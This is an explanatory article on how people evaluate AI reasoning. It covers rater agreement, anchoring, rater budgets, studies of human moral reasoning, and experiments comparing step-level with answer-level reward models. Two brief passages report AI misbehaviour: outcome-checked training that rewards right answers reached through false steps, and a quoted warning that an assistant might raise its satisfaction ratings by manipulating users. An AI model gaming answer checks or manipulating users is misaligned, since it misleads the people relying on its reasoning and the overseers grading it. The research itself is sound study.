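Two raters will sometimes agree by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 steps. They agree that 80 are correct and 10 are incorrect. On five steps only the first rater sees an error, and on another five only the second does. They agree on 90 of the 100 steps, so the observed agreement is 0.90.

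Each rater marked 85% of the steps correct and 15% incorrect. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would both have chosen "correct" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and "incorrect" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

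Now suppose they agree that 45 steps are correct and 45 are incorrect, and disagree on 10, as before. The observed agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa values from datasets with different proportions of errors are therefore hard to compare.

In GRACE, between 29% and 49% of steps were unfaithful, depending on the source of the questions. At those rates, a kappa of 0.82 means that two raters gave the same label to a little over 90% of steps. This is a good result, particularly because Pham and colleagues chose test traces on which three language models had disagreed. Sun and colleagues credit the high agreement in LSR-Ben partly to the discussion rounds, so its percentages don't show how often raters agreed on their own. Sun and colleagues also give 76.4% as the overall rate of full agreement, although the rates for their nine subjects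 average about 81%.

A single kappa can also hide low agreement on some categories. When Chen and colleagues compared a model's labels for DeepSeek-R1's paragraphs with their own, kappa was 0.81 with all labels pooled but 0.59 when each category counted equally. Agreement was lower on rare categories, such as passages where DeepSeek-R1 works out why an earlier attempt failed.

### Why agreement is not correctness

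Raters who share a misunderstanding, or follow the same incomplete instructions, will agree and still be wrong. In an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the instructions mention only factual accuracy, every rater may pass the answer, even though someone relying on it would miss the deadline.

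Adding more raters cancels out random slips but not errors that most raters share. If each rater judges a step correctly 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. But if a step contains a tempting mistake that each rater has only a 40% chance of spotting, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%.

Discussion, which the LSR-Ben procedure allows, could help here if the one person who sees the mistake can explain it, but it could also lead that person to give in. Agreement after discussion could be high either way, so researchers also need cases with known answers, like the test questions in PRM800K.

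Readers often can't tell how much raters agreed. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts written by AI. More than half of the papers did not report whether their raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

### Labels that a model has already filled in

Showing raters a model's labels and asking them to correct any mistakes can cut the cost of labelling. But it risks anchoring, where people's answers shift towards the first answer they see.

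In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions in New York about Covid vaccines, and chose the themes that applied. Some worked unaided. Others saw a list of suggested themes, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with the suggested themes already highlighted.

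The suggestions did not save time overall. Unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 for those with highlighted suggestions and about 78 for those with a written list from the same model. However, the groups with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, and the experiment can't separate the time spent on that question from the time spent labelling. If the question took 12 seconds or more, highlighting did not slow the labelling itself and may even have sped it up a little.

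The effect on the labels was clearer. Workers tended to accept the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared. They also felt more confident in their answers, although they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the models, the models' scores rose. This is circular, because the models' own suggestions had influenced the labels.

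Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a calculation, so the model's label may influence raters less when they judge reasoning steps. A rater can recompute 5% of 999 regardless of the label shown. But when raters can't check a step themselves, they have little else to go on and may rely on the model's label even more than when choosing themes.

Pham and colleagues divided the work differently. For their training set, they mostly used traces that three language models labelled the same way, and no person reviewed them. For the test set, they gave people the traces that the models disagreed about. This avoids wasting people's time on easy cases, but it can't catch mistakes that all three models share.

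### More steps or more raters

A researcher who can pay for 1,000 judgements could have 1,000 items judged by one person each, or 50 items judged by 20 people each. The better choice depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

Suppose the aim is an average, such as the proportion of steps that a model gets right. Let N be the number of items and K the number of raters for each. If raters' errors are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

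(variance between items + variance between raters / K) / N

When the total budget N × K is fixed, this is smallest at K = 1, because a second rating of the same step reduces only the noise from raters, while rating a new step reduces both kinds of noise. Consistent with this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems based on human ratings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

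A researcher needs more than a few raters per item to measure reliably how people are divided on it. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that most raters put in the same category, though the raters are much closer to unanimous about one of them.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, examined this choice. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five real sets of ratings, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters. Many items with a few raters each worked best for measuring agreement with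 the majority label. Capturing the full spread of opinion required fewer items and many more raters, generally more than ten per item. About 1,000 ratings were often enough when the split suited the measure.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting even more ratings per item, as many as 100, can make comparisons between models more reproducible on a fixed budget. Raters have habits, such as being strict on every item, so their errors aren't fully independent. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took these habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings.

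None of this work used reasoning steps. A calculation is either right or wrong, so two or three raters and a way to settle disputes may be enough. Whether a step is misleading, or a poor but valid suggestion, is closer to opinion. A single label discards the disagreement about such steps, while many ratings on a smaller sample would show how divided people are.

### Where raters agree and where expertise runs out

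Sun and colleagues report rater agreement by subject. All three raters agreed on 92% of the inductive problems (working out a rule from examples), 87% of the physics problems, 76% of the biology problems and 72% of the questions that mix several kinds of logic. Biology had the highest share of errors that came from false outside knowledge, at 44%, compared with 20% in physics and 13% in chemistry. This may mean that raters agree more easily on calculations than on specialist facts, although four science subjects are too few to be sure.

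Raters agreed more often about sound solutions than flawed ones. In physics, they were unanimous on 93% of the solutions without errors and 80% of those with an error. For mixed logic, the figures were 81% and 64%. Part of the gap arises because three raters may all see that a solution is wrong but place the first error at different steps. Naming the type of error is even harder. In GRACE, agreement (kappa) was lower on the error category than on whether a step was faithful.

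These figures probably make raters look more reliable than they are, because the hardest cases are missing. LSR-Ben's raters could skip a solution if they didn't know enough about the subject. Sun and colleagues also removed solutions on which all three raters still disagreed, and those with a wrong final answer in which the raters had found no error. Overall, they discarded about 15%. PRM800K began with nearly 1.1 million labels, but Lightman and colleagues dropped about a quarter, which came from test questions or from tasks the rater couldn't complete.

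Length also limits step-by-step labelling. LSR-Ben's raters needed 10 minutes for about 14 steps. At that pace, a 190-paragraph DeepSeek-R1 trace would take over two hours, and the rater would have to remember much more of the earlier reasoning.

In the GRACE test set, about half of the traces with an unfaithful step still ended with the correct answer. If raters miss the unfaithful step in one of these traces, researchers can't detect the mistake by checking the final answer, as they could if the answer were wrong.

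## Studies that record how people themselves reason

A rater who marks a step wrong shows that she can spot the mistake, but not how she would have solved the problem herself. Most feedback tools don't record that reasoning. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback, all of which save only preferences or rankings. One of them, DxHF, splits two answers into claims so that raters can compare them point by point, but it still saves only which answer the rater preferred.

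Psychologists use several methods to study how people reach their own answers. They cannot observe reasoning directly with any of these methods, so they infer it from what people say or do.

| Method | What researchers record | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | What a person says while solving a problem | The steps she took, and their order |
| Interview | Her answers to questions about how she decides | The factors and rules she uses, or believes she uses |
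| Choice with a reason | Each choice and her explanation of it | What decided that particular case |
| Information board | Which hidden facts she uncovers, in what order and for how long | Which facts she gives priority |
| Eye tracking | Where she looks, in what order and for how long | What she attends to, and how hard she finds the decision |
| Altered test case | Whether her choice changes when a feature she called important changes | Whether the feature affects her choices in the way she says |

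Suppose a doctor compares two patients on an information board, where she has to click on a fact to see it. If she never uncovers their working hours, the hours can't have affected her choice. But she may study their criminal records for a long time and still decide to ignore them. Eye tracking also can't show whether she used a fact she looked at.

Researchers can check what she says by altering the test cases. If she claims that waiting time matters only after five years, they could raise one patient's wait from two years to four, and then from four to six. If she is right, only the second change should affect her choice. If neither does, the other patient may be too far ahead on other factors, so the test works best on close cases.

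In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues suggest combining several methods and placing more confidence in conclusions that the methods agree on. Researchers don't yet know which combination is most reliable.

### Thinking aloud on a large scale

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. Psychologists have used the method to study how people play chess and solve physics problems, and to build early computer models of thought. The classic studies had only one or a few participants, because researchers had to transcribe the recordings and label the steps by hand.

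Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software prompted anyone who went quiet.

A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the player's search. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A player multiplies 8 by 4, gets 32 and gives up on that. She then asks whether she can make 3, since 3 × 8 is 24. She works out that 4 − 2 is 2 and that adding 1 gives 3. On the map, one branch leads from {1, 2, 4, 8} to {1, 2, 32} and stops. Another runs through {1, 2, 8} and {3, 8} to 24. The map also shows that she set 3 as a subgoal before she knew how to reach it.

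Two of the researchers each coded 50 recordings by hand, which took them just over eight hours on average. At that pace, the 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model they used, took less than two hours and cost $74. Its maps matched the researchers' maps less closely than those matched each other, and Wurgaft and colleagues advise some caution in interpreting the model's maps.

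The recordings also missed some of the players' thinking. About 19% of the original 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. In the usable ones, players mentioned setting a subgoal only 9% of the time. They may have rarely set subgoals, or set them without saying so.

Talking might also change how people think. To test this, the researchers had 60 more people play without instructions to think aloud. They solved 53% of their problems, while people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud slowed people down, from 118 seconds per problem to 125. But both groups found the same problems hard, so there was no sign that it changed how they reasoned. This evidence is indirect, since two groups can struggle with the same problems and still approach them differently. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite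 a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

Arithmetic suits this method because each operation is easy to put into words. The steps in a moral decision are less clear, since people may weigh several considerations at once.

### Interviews about who should get a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Participants imagined that they were on a hospital committee designing the rules. The interviews covered their reasoning in three stages:

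1. Participants said which facts about a patient should count and which should not.
2. They chose between two patients in three cases and explained their choices. The first case set two facts they had called relevant against each other. The other two were the same for everyone, and came from an earlier study in which people had often changed their answers.
3. They rated how well five strategies, such as going with their gut or adding up weighted factors, matched how they had decided.

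Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and then discussed their differences. They found that 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a fact in some other non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one or two children lost a parent. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

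A linear model, which adds up weighted points, can't express these rules. Its score for a patient has the form

score = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × dependants + w₃ × years waiting + …

In the model, every dependant adds the same amount, w₂. No value of w₂ fits someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants, because for them the first dependant should add a lot and the second should add nothing. A developer could replace the number of dependants with a yes-or-no question, but the model would then be wrong for people who do count them.

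Some participants also let one fact affect the importance of another. Two said that dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A linear model gives dependants the same weight whatever the patient's age.

The points system did suit some people. In difficult cases, four participants added up points for each patient, while eight based their decision on a single fact. Two of those eight chose different patients in the same case, because one considered only years of life gained and the other considered only time on the waiting list.

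During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in kidney-allocation experiments.

The interviews can't establish how common threshold rules are, because they covered only 20 participants with three cases each. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't detect considerations participants didn't mention, and that people might reason differently about real patients.

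### Whether people choose the same way twice

If people change their minds within an interview, their answers to a one-off survey may not represent a settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to make 60 kidney-allocation choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up in every session, with the patients and facts in varying order to make the repeats harder to recognise.

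For each repeated case, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more common choice. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

The larger of the two studies had 52 participants with enough answers to analyse. On three easy cases, they made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on average. On three controversial cases, they departed from it 12–14% of the time. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six cases.

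If someone departs from her usual choice 13% of the time, two of her answers to the same case will differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). A model that always gives the same answer to that case can match at most 87% of hers.

In one controversial case, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Their choices were less stable on close calls, where a model fitted to those choices gave the two patients similar scores.

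Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people were changing the rule behind their choices. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible cases. The researchers also simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and two models of the same simulated person agreed on only about 89%, because 60 choices are too few to recover a rule exactly. About half of the disagreement in the real data could therefore have arisen even if nobody had changed their rule or made a mistake.

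Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with a similar design. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

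People also changed in different ways. The most stable group (147 people) relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. The least stable group (153 people) used many facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on this group's choices also predicted those choices less accurately.

People may have shown the first pattern because they got tired and took a shortcut, or because they worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should generally ignore changes caused by fatigue but follow those that come from reflection. Fatigue and reflection can produce identical choices, so a developer needs to know people's reasons to tell them apart.

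### Can people say why they chose?

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't accurately report why they made a choice. In one experiment, shoppers inspected a row of four pairs of stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why someone would make them, which may be right but which an onlooker could also have come up with.

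Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the validity of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are paying attention to, either as they work or immediately afterwards, because it is still in short-term memory. They can't report a process that never reached their attention, and when researchers ask about causes or motives, people may have to infer an answer. On this view, a Game of 24 player who says "four minus two" is reporting a thought, while a shopper who explains why she chose a pair of stockings is inferring the reason.

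The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is strongest against reports of causes, while Ericsson and Simon mainly defend reports of what people attend to. Thinking aloud is better supported than an interview that asks for reasons.

The kidney interviews fall in between, since participants gave reasons while deciding. Their comments on particular cases were more informative than their general descriptions. Many said that adding up weighted factors best described their strategy, but they could say only which factors mattered more, not by how much. They also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

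The larger stability study compared reports with choices more directly. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each fact influenced their decisions. Keswani and colleagues compared these scores with each fact's importance in a model fitted to the person's choices. Surprisingly, the mismatch was largest for people whose answers were most stable. The researchers say the likely reason is that these people based their choices on very few facts but reported that more were relevant.

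This could support Nisbett and Wilson if people listed facts they thought ought to matter. But someone who uses waiting time only to break ties could truthfully call it relevant, even though it rarely changes her choice. The difference between groups was also only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in writing.

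Corneille and Gawronski (2024) defend self-reports in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*. Implicit measures infer people's attitudes indirectly, often from how quickly they respond to pairs of words or pictures. Keswani and colleagues cite the article in *Position* to support their claim that people's own accounts, though imperfect, are more accurate than many alternatives. But the article compares self-reports with implicit measures, and a person can report her attitudes accurately without knowing what caused a particular choice. It therefore gives limited support to the idea that people can explain their decisions.

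How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to learn. A shopper who denies that an item's position affected her choice is wrong, so her explanation would be a poor basis for predicting her next choice. But she is probably right that position shouldn't matter to her, so her answer is still useful if the goal is an AI system that reasons in ways she would endorse.

### Letting people correct a model of their own rule

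In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues propose showing people a model of how they seem to decide and letting them edit it. The system would learn a simple model from a person's choices and display it as a set of rules or as graphs. One graph might show how a patient's priority rises with the number of dependants while everything else stays the same. A user who cares only whether a patient has any dependants could flatten the line after one dependant. She could then check whether she agrees with the new rule's results in other cases.

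The edits would be useful even if the model couldn't represent exactly what she wanted, because they would show where it falls short. The process might also help people who don't yet know how they want to decide.

This is a proposal, and Keswani and colleagues note that little is known about how easily people can express their reasoning through graphs. Speech or writing may feel more natural, but developers would then need a reliable way to translate people's words into a model. Anchoring is also a risk, because people might accept a plausible but mistaken account of their own reasoning.

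Editing also requires deciding what to do when people's stated reasons conflict with their choices, as when the hiring manager says she values educational diversity but favours elite universities. Machine learning researchers have usually trusted choices over stated preferences, which here would preserve the bias. But following only what she says could also go wrong, for example if she is just saying what she thinks others want to hear.

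Keswani and colleagues instead suggest showing the manager the conflict in private, where she has less reason to be defensive. The system would ask her why she thinks the conflict exists and whether to change the model or the decision. If she hadn't noticed her preference for elite universities and doesn't want it, she could tell the system to avoid it, and it would show her how it had done so.

The conflict might also come from an error in the model. If elite graduates in her data tended to have more work experience, the model might attribute the effect of experience to the university. The system could help check this with altered test cases, by showing her several pairs of candidates whose records are identical except for the university. It would use several pairs because a single choice may not be stable. If she kept choosing the elite graduate, the university would be affecting her decisions,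 and she would have to decide whether it should.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how best to resolve such conflicts. Even a manager who says she wants to ignore which university candidates attended may feel differently when she sees whom the revised model would select.

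## Training experiments that compare judging steps with judging answers

People take minutes to label the steps of a solution, while a program can check the final answer almost instantly. Step labels are therefore worth collecting only if they produce better models. "Better" could mean more right answers or fewer wrong steps on the way to them, and the first large experiment had different results on these two measures.

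### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared judging steps with judging answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and written solutions. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,100 of the problems and tested it on 1,319 others.

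The researchers trained the model in several ways:

- Imitation: the model learned to reproduce the written solutions, steps included.
- Answer checks: the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, learned to imitate ones that ended correctly, and repeated the cycle. Some versions started from imitation and others from a prompt with five worked examples.
- Reward models: the cycle was the same, but the model imitated whatever a reward model scored highest.

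Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned from automatic answer checks. The process reward model learned from people, who marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was false or that would have to be undone to get the right answer. This produced only 1,560 usable solutions, with about 9,900 step labels, so they started the process reward model from a copy of the outcome reward model. It had therefore learned from both kinds of feedback.

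In the test, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Final-answer error is the percentage of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the percentage of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step in the reasoning. People judged the steps on 200 problems for each version.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
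|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
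| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, although an answer check uses only a number and imitation uses a full written solution. But the model trained on answer checks made a mistake in its reasoning on almost 20% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with about 11% for the model trained by imitation.

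One of its solutions shows how this happens. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Training on answer checks rewards solutions like this despite the false step. Final-answer error counts the solution as a success, but trace error counts it as a failure, because trace error covers only problems with correct answers and so measures the mistakes that an answer check misses.

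Imitation is a form of process feedback, but nobody judges the model's own steps. Comparing the two reward models is the fairer test of judging steps against judging answers, and it showed only a small difference. With the imitation-trained model, trace error was 3.5% using the process reward model and 4.4% using the outcome reward model, a difference of about two solutions on 200 problems. After reinforcement learning, the process version did no better on either measure.

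The outcome reward model did well because it had learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer checks it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps seldom lead to right answers. An assistant, by contrast, might get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

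The trace error rates are averages over two raters who often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. Imitation has the lower error rate either way, but the measured rates depend a great deal on who was judging.

### Picking the best of 1,860 solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared reward models trained on feedback about steps with ones trained on feedback about final answers, using the harder competition problems in the MATH benchmark. They had a version of GPT-4 that puts each step on its own line write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. They did not use the reward models to train GPT-4 itself.

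The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these gives the probability that every step is correct. For the five-step disease solution, where step 3 contains the base-rate mistake, the scores might be

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

The product can't be higher than the lowest step score, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also penalizes longer solutions. A solution with 20 steps at 0.95 each scores 0.36, although none of its steps looks bad. Some researchers use the lowest step score instead, which would be 0.40 for the disease solution and 0.95 for the 20-step solution.

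The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

Some of the MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training text, so Lightman and colleagues also used exam questions published after that text was collected. Three sets came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and one from the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

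| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model scored lower than a simple vote on all three AP exams, while the process reward model scored highest on every exam. The question sets are small, though, and the process reward model's lead over the vote in physics is two questions.

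These scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. By January 2025, a model with only 7 billion parameters was getting 87% on MATH by majority vote over eight solutions, according to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still useful, provided it was fair.

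### Choosing what to label, and whether the comparison was fair

Most of the solutions that people labelled for PRM800K were "convincing" ones with wrong answers, meaning that the current process reward model scored them highly. Labelling obviously bad solutions teaches the model little because it already gives them low scores. A convincing solution with a wrong answer contains at least one mistake that the model failed to detect.

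Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to have people label a second, randomly chosen set to see how much this helped, so they simulated the labelling. Their large process reward model, trained on the human labels, replaced the raters and labelled solutions for training much smaller reward models. One small model, trained on a single solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the most convincing with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong.

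They estimated that labelling 1,000 solutions selected this way was as useful as labelling about 2,600 random ones. The gain seemed to shrink at the largest size they tried, perhaps because they could be less selective when choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000. They also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, but this was unstable and didn't improve the results.

The 78% and 72% are harder to compare because the reward models trained on different solutions as well as different feedback. The process reward model trained on selected solutions, most of them wrong. The outcome reward model trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that shared no solutions with PRM800K. Answer checks also mark a solution right when it reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning, which might hurt the outcome reward model further.

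The simulated raters made a controlled comparison possible. Lightman and colleagues took between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

1. The large reward model judged the steps.
2. The large reward model judged each solution as a whole.
3. A program checked the final answer.

The researchers then trained small reward models on each set of labels and used them to choose among 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training-set size. The large reward model's judgements of whole solutions came second, ahead of answer checks, because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

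This is the paper's strongest evidence that step labels themselves help, because nothing else differed. However, the labels came from a model. They may be more consistent than people's labels and therefore easier to learn from, so the advantage could be smaller with human raters.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of judging steps to the difficulty of locating mistakes. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from another solution labelled wrong unless the label also locates the error. The theorem by Jia and colleagues doesn't rule out this explanation, because it assumes that the total mark is the sum of the marks for the steps, which isn't true of an answer check.

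"Let's Verify Step by Step" also suggests that its results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues. In its simulation, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of answer checking, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Step labelling did better when both methods had plenty of data. The choice of maths problems may also matter, since GSM8K solutions are shorter and leave fewer places for mistakes to go unnoticed.

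### Labels without people

Human step labelling is generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets, according to *StepWiser* (2025), and researchers soon looked for ways to do without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the rater with a simple test: can a model still get to the right answer from here? To label a step, they gave the solution up to that point to a second model, the "completer", which finished it eight times. They could then label the step in either of two ways:

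- Hard label: the step is good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
- Soft label: the step's score is the share of continuations that do.

If three of the eight continuations succeed, the hard label is "good" and the soft label is 0.375.

The method measures how promising a position is, not whether the last step was correct. In the disease solution, a completer that receives the first three steps may ignore the mistake in step 3, count the positive tests and answer 2%. Step 3 would then get a good label. Using more continuations lets more wrong steps through. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time.

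Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If a completer finds the answer only 10% of the time from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will be labelled bad.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell with more continuations, as expected from the arithmetic. But these steps came from GSM8K, whose problems are easy, so a completer rarely fails when the steps so far are correct.

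The labels were good enough to train a process reward model, which Wang and colleagues then used in reinforcement learning, a step Lightman and colleagues had not tried. Training with this reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Rewarding each step therefore helped more, although both reward models had learned only from checks of final answers, the outcome model directly and the process model through the continuations.

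On MATH, the automatic labels even worked better than PRM800K's human labels for picking among another model's solutions. Wang and colleagues caution that this may be partly because their dataset was four times as large, and because the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which look different from those of the weaker open models in the test. They leave open how much the errors in their own labels matter.

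The main drawback is the amount of computation required. At eight continuations per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, a later method, reduces this number by searching only for the first error. OmegaPRM tests a step in the middle of the solution. If the completer can still reach the correct answer from there, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then takes about four tests, or 32 continuations. The search can miss an early mistake if the completer recovers from it.

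The other automatic method is to ask a capable language model whether each step is correct. The model judges the step itself, so a lucky recovery later doesn't matter. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as passing a large model's ability to detect errors on to a smaller one, which presumably also learns to miss the errors the large model misses.

### How the automatic labels compare with human ones

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. They tested each version on choosing the best of eight solutions, with scores averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench, the benchmark of first errors marked by experts.

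The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how often the reward model finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a solution with no errors. The score is low if either percentage is low, and a reward model that accepts every solution scores zero because it never finds an error.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
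|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the first test, the source of the labels made hardly any difference, and none of the four reward models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues write that human labels did worst here, but their figures show a lower score for the Math-Shepherd data. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels clearly did best, despite having the fewest training samples.

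The two tests disagree for the same reason as the two measures of Uesato and colleagues. Picking the best of eight gives credit for a right answer regardless of the reasoning, so a reward model that rejects a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer gains nothing and may lose a point. Zhang and colleagues checked such solutions by hand and found that flawed reasoning behind right answers became more common as the problems got harder.

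ProcessBench contains some of these cases. The reward model trained on human labels found the error in 38% of them on average, compared with 4% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since that step usually contains the answer, these models were largely checking answers.

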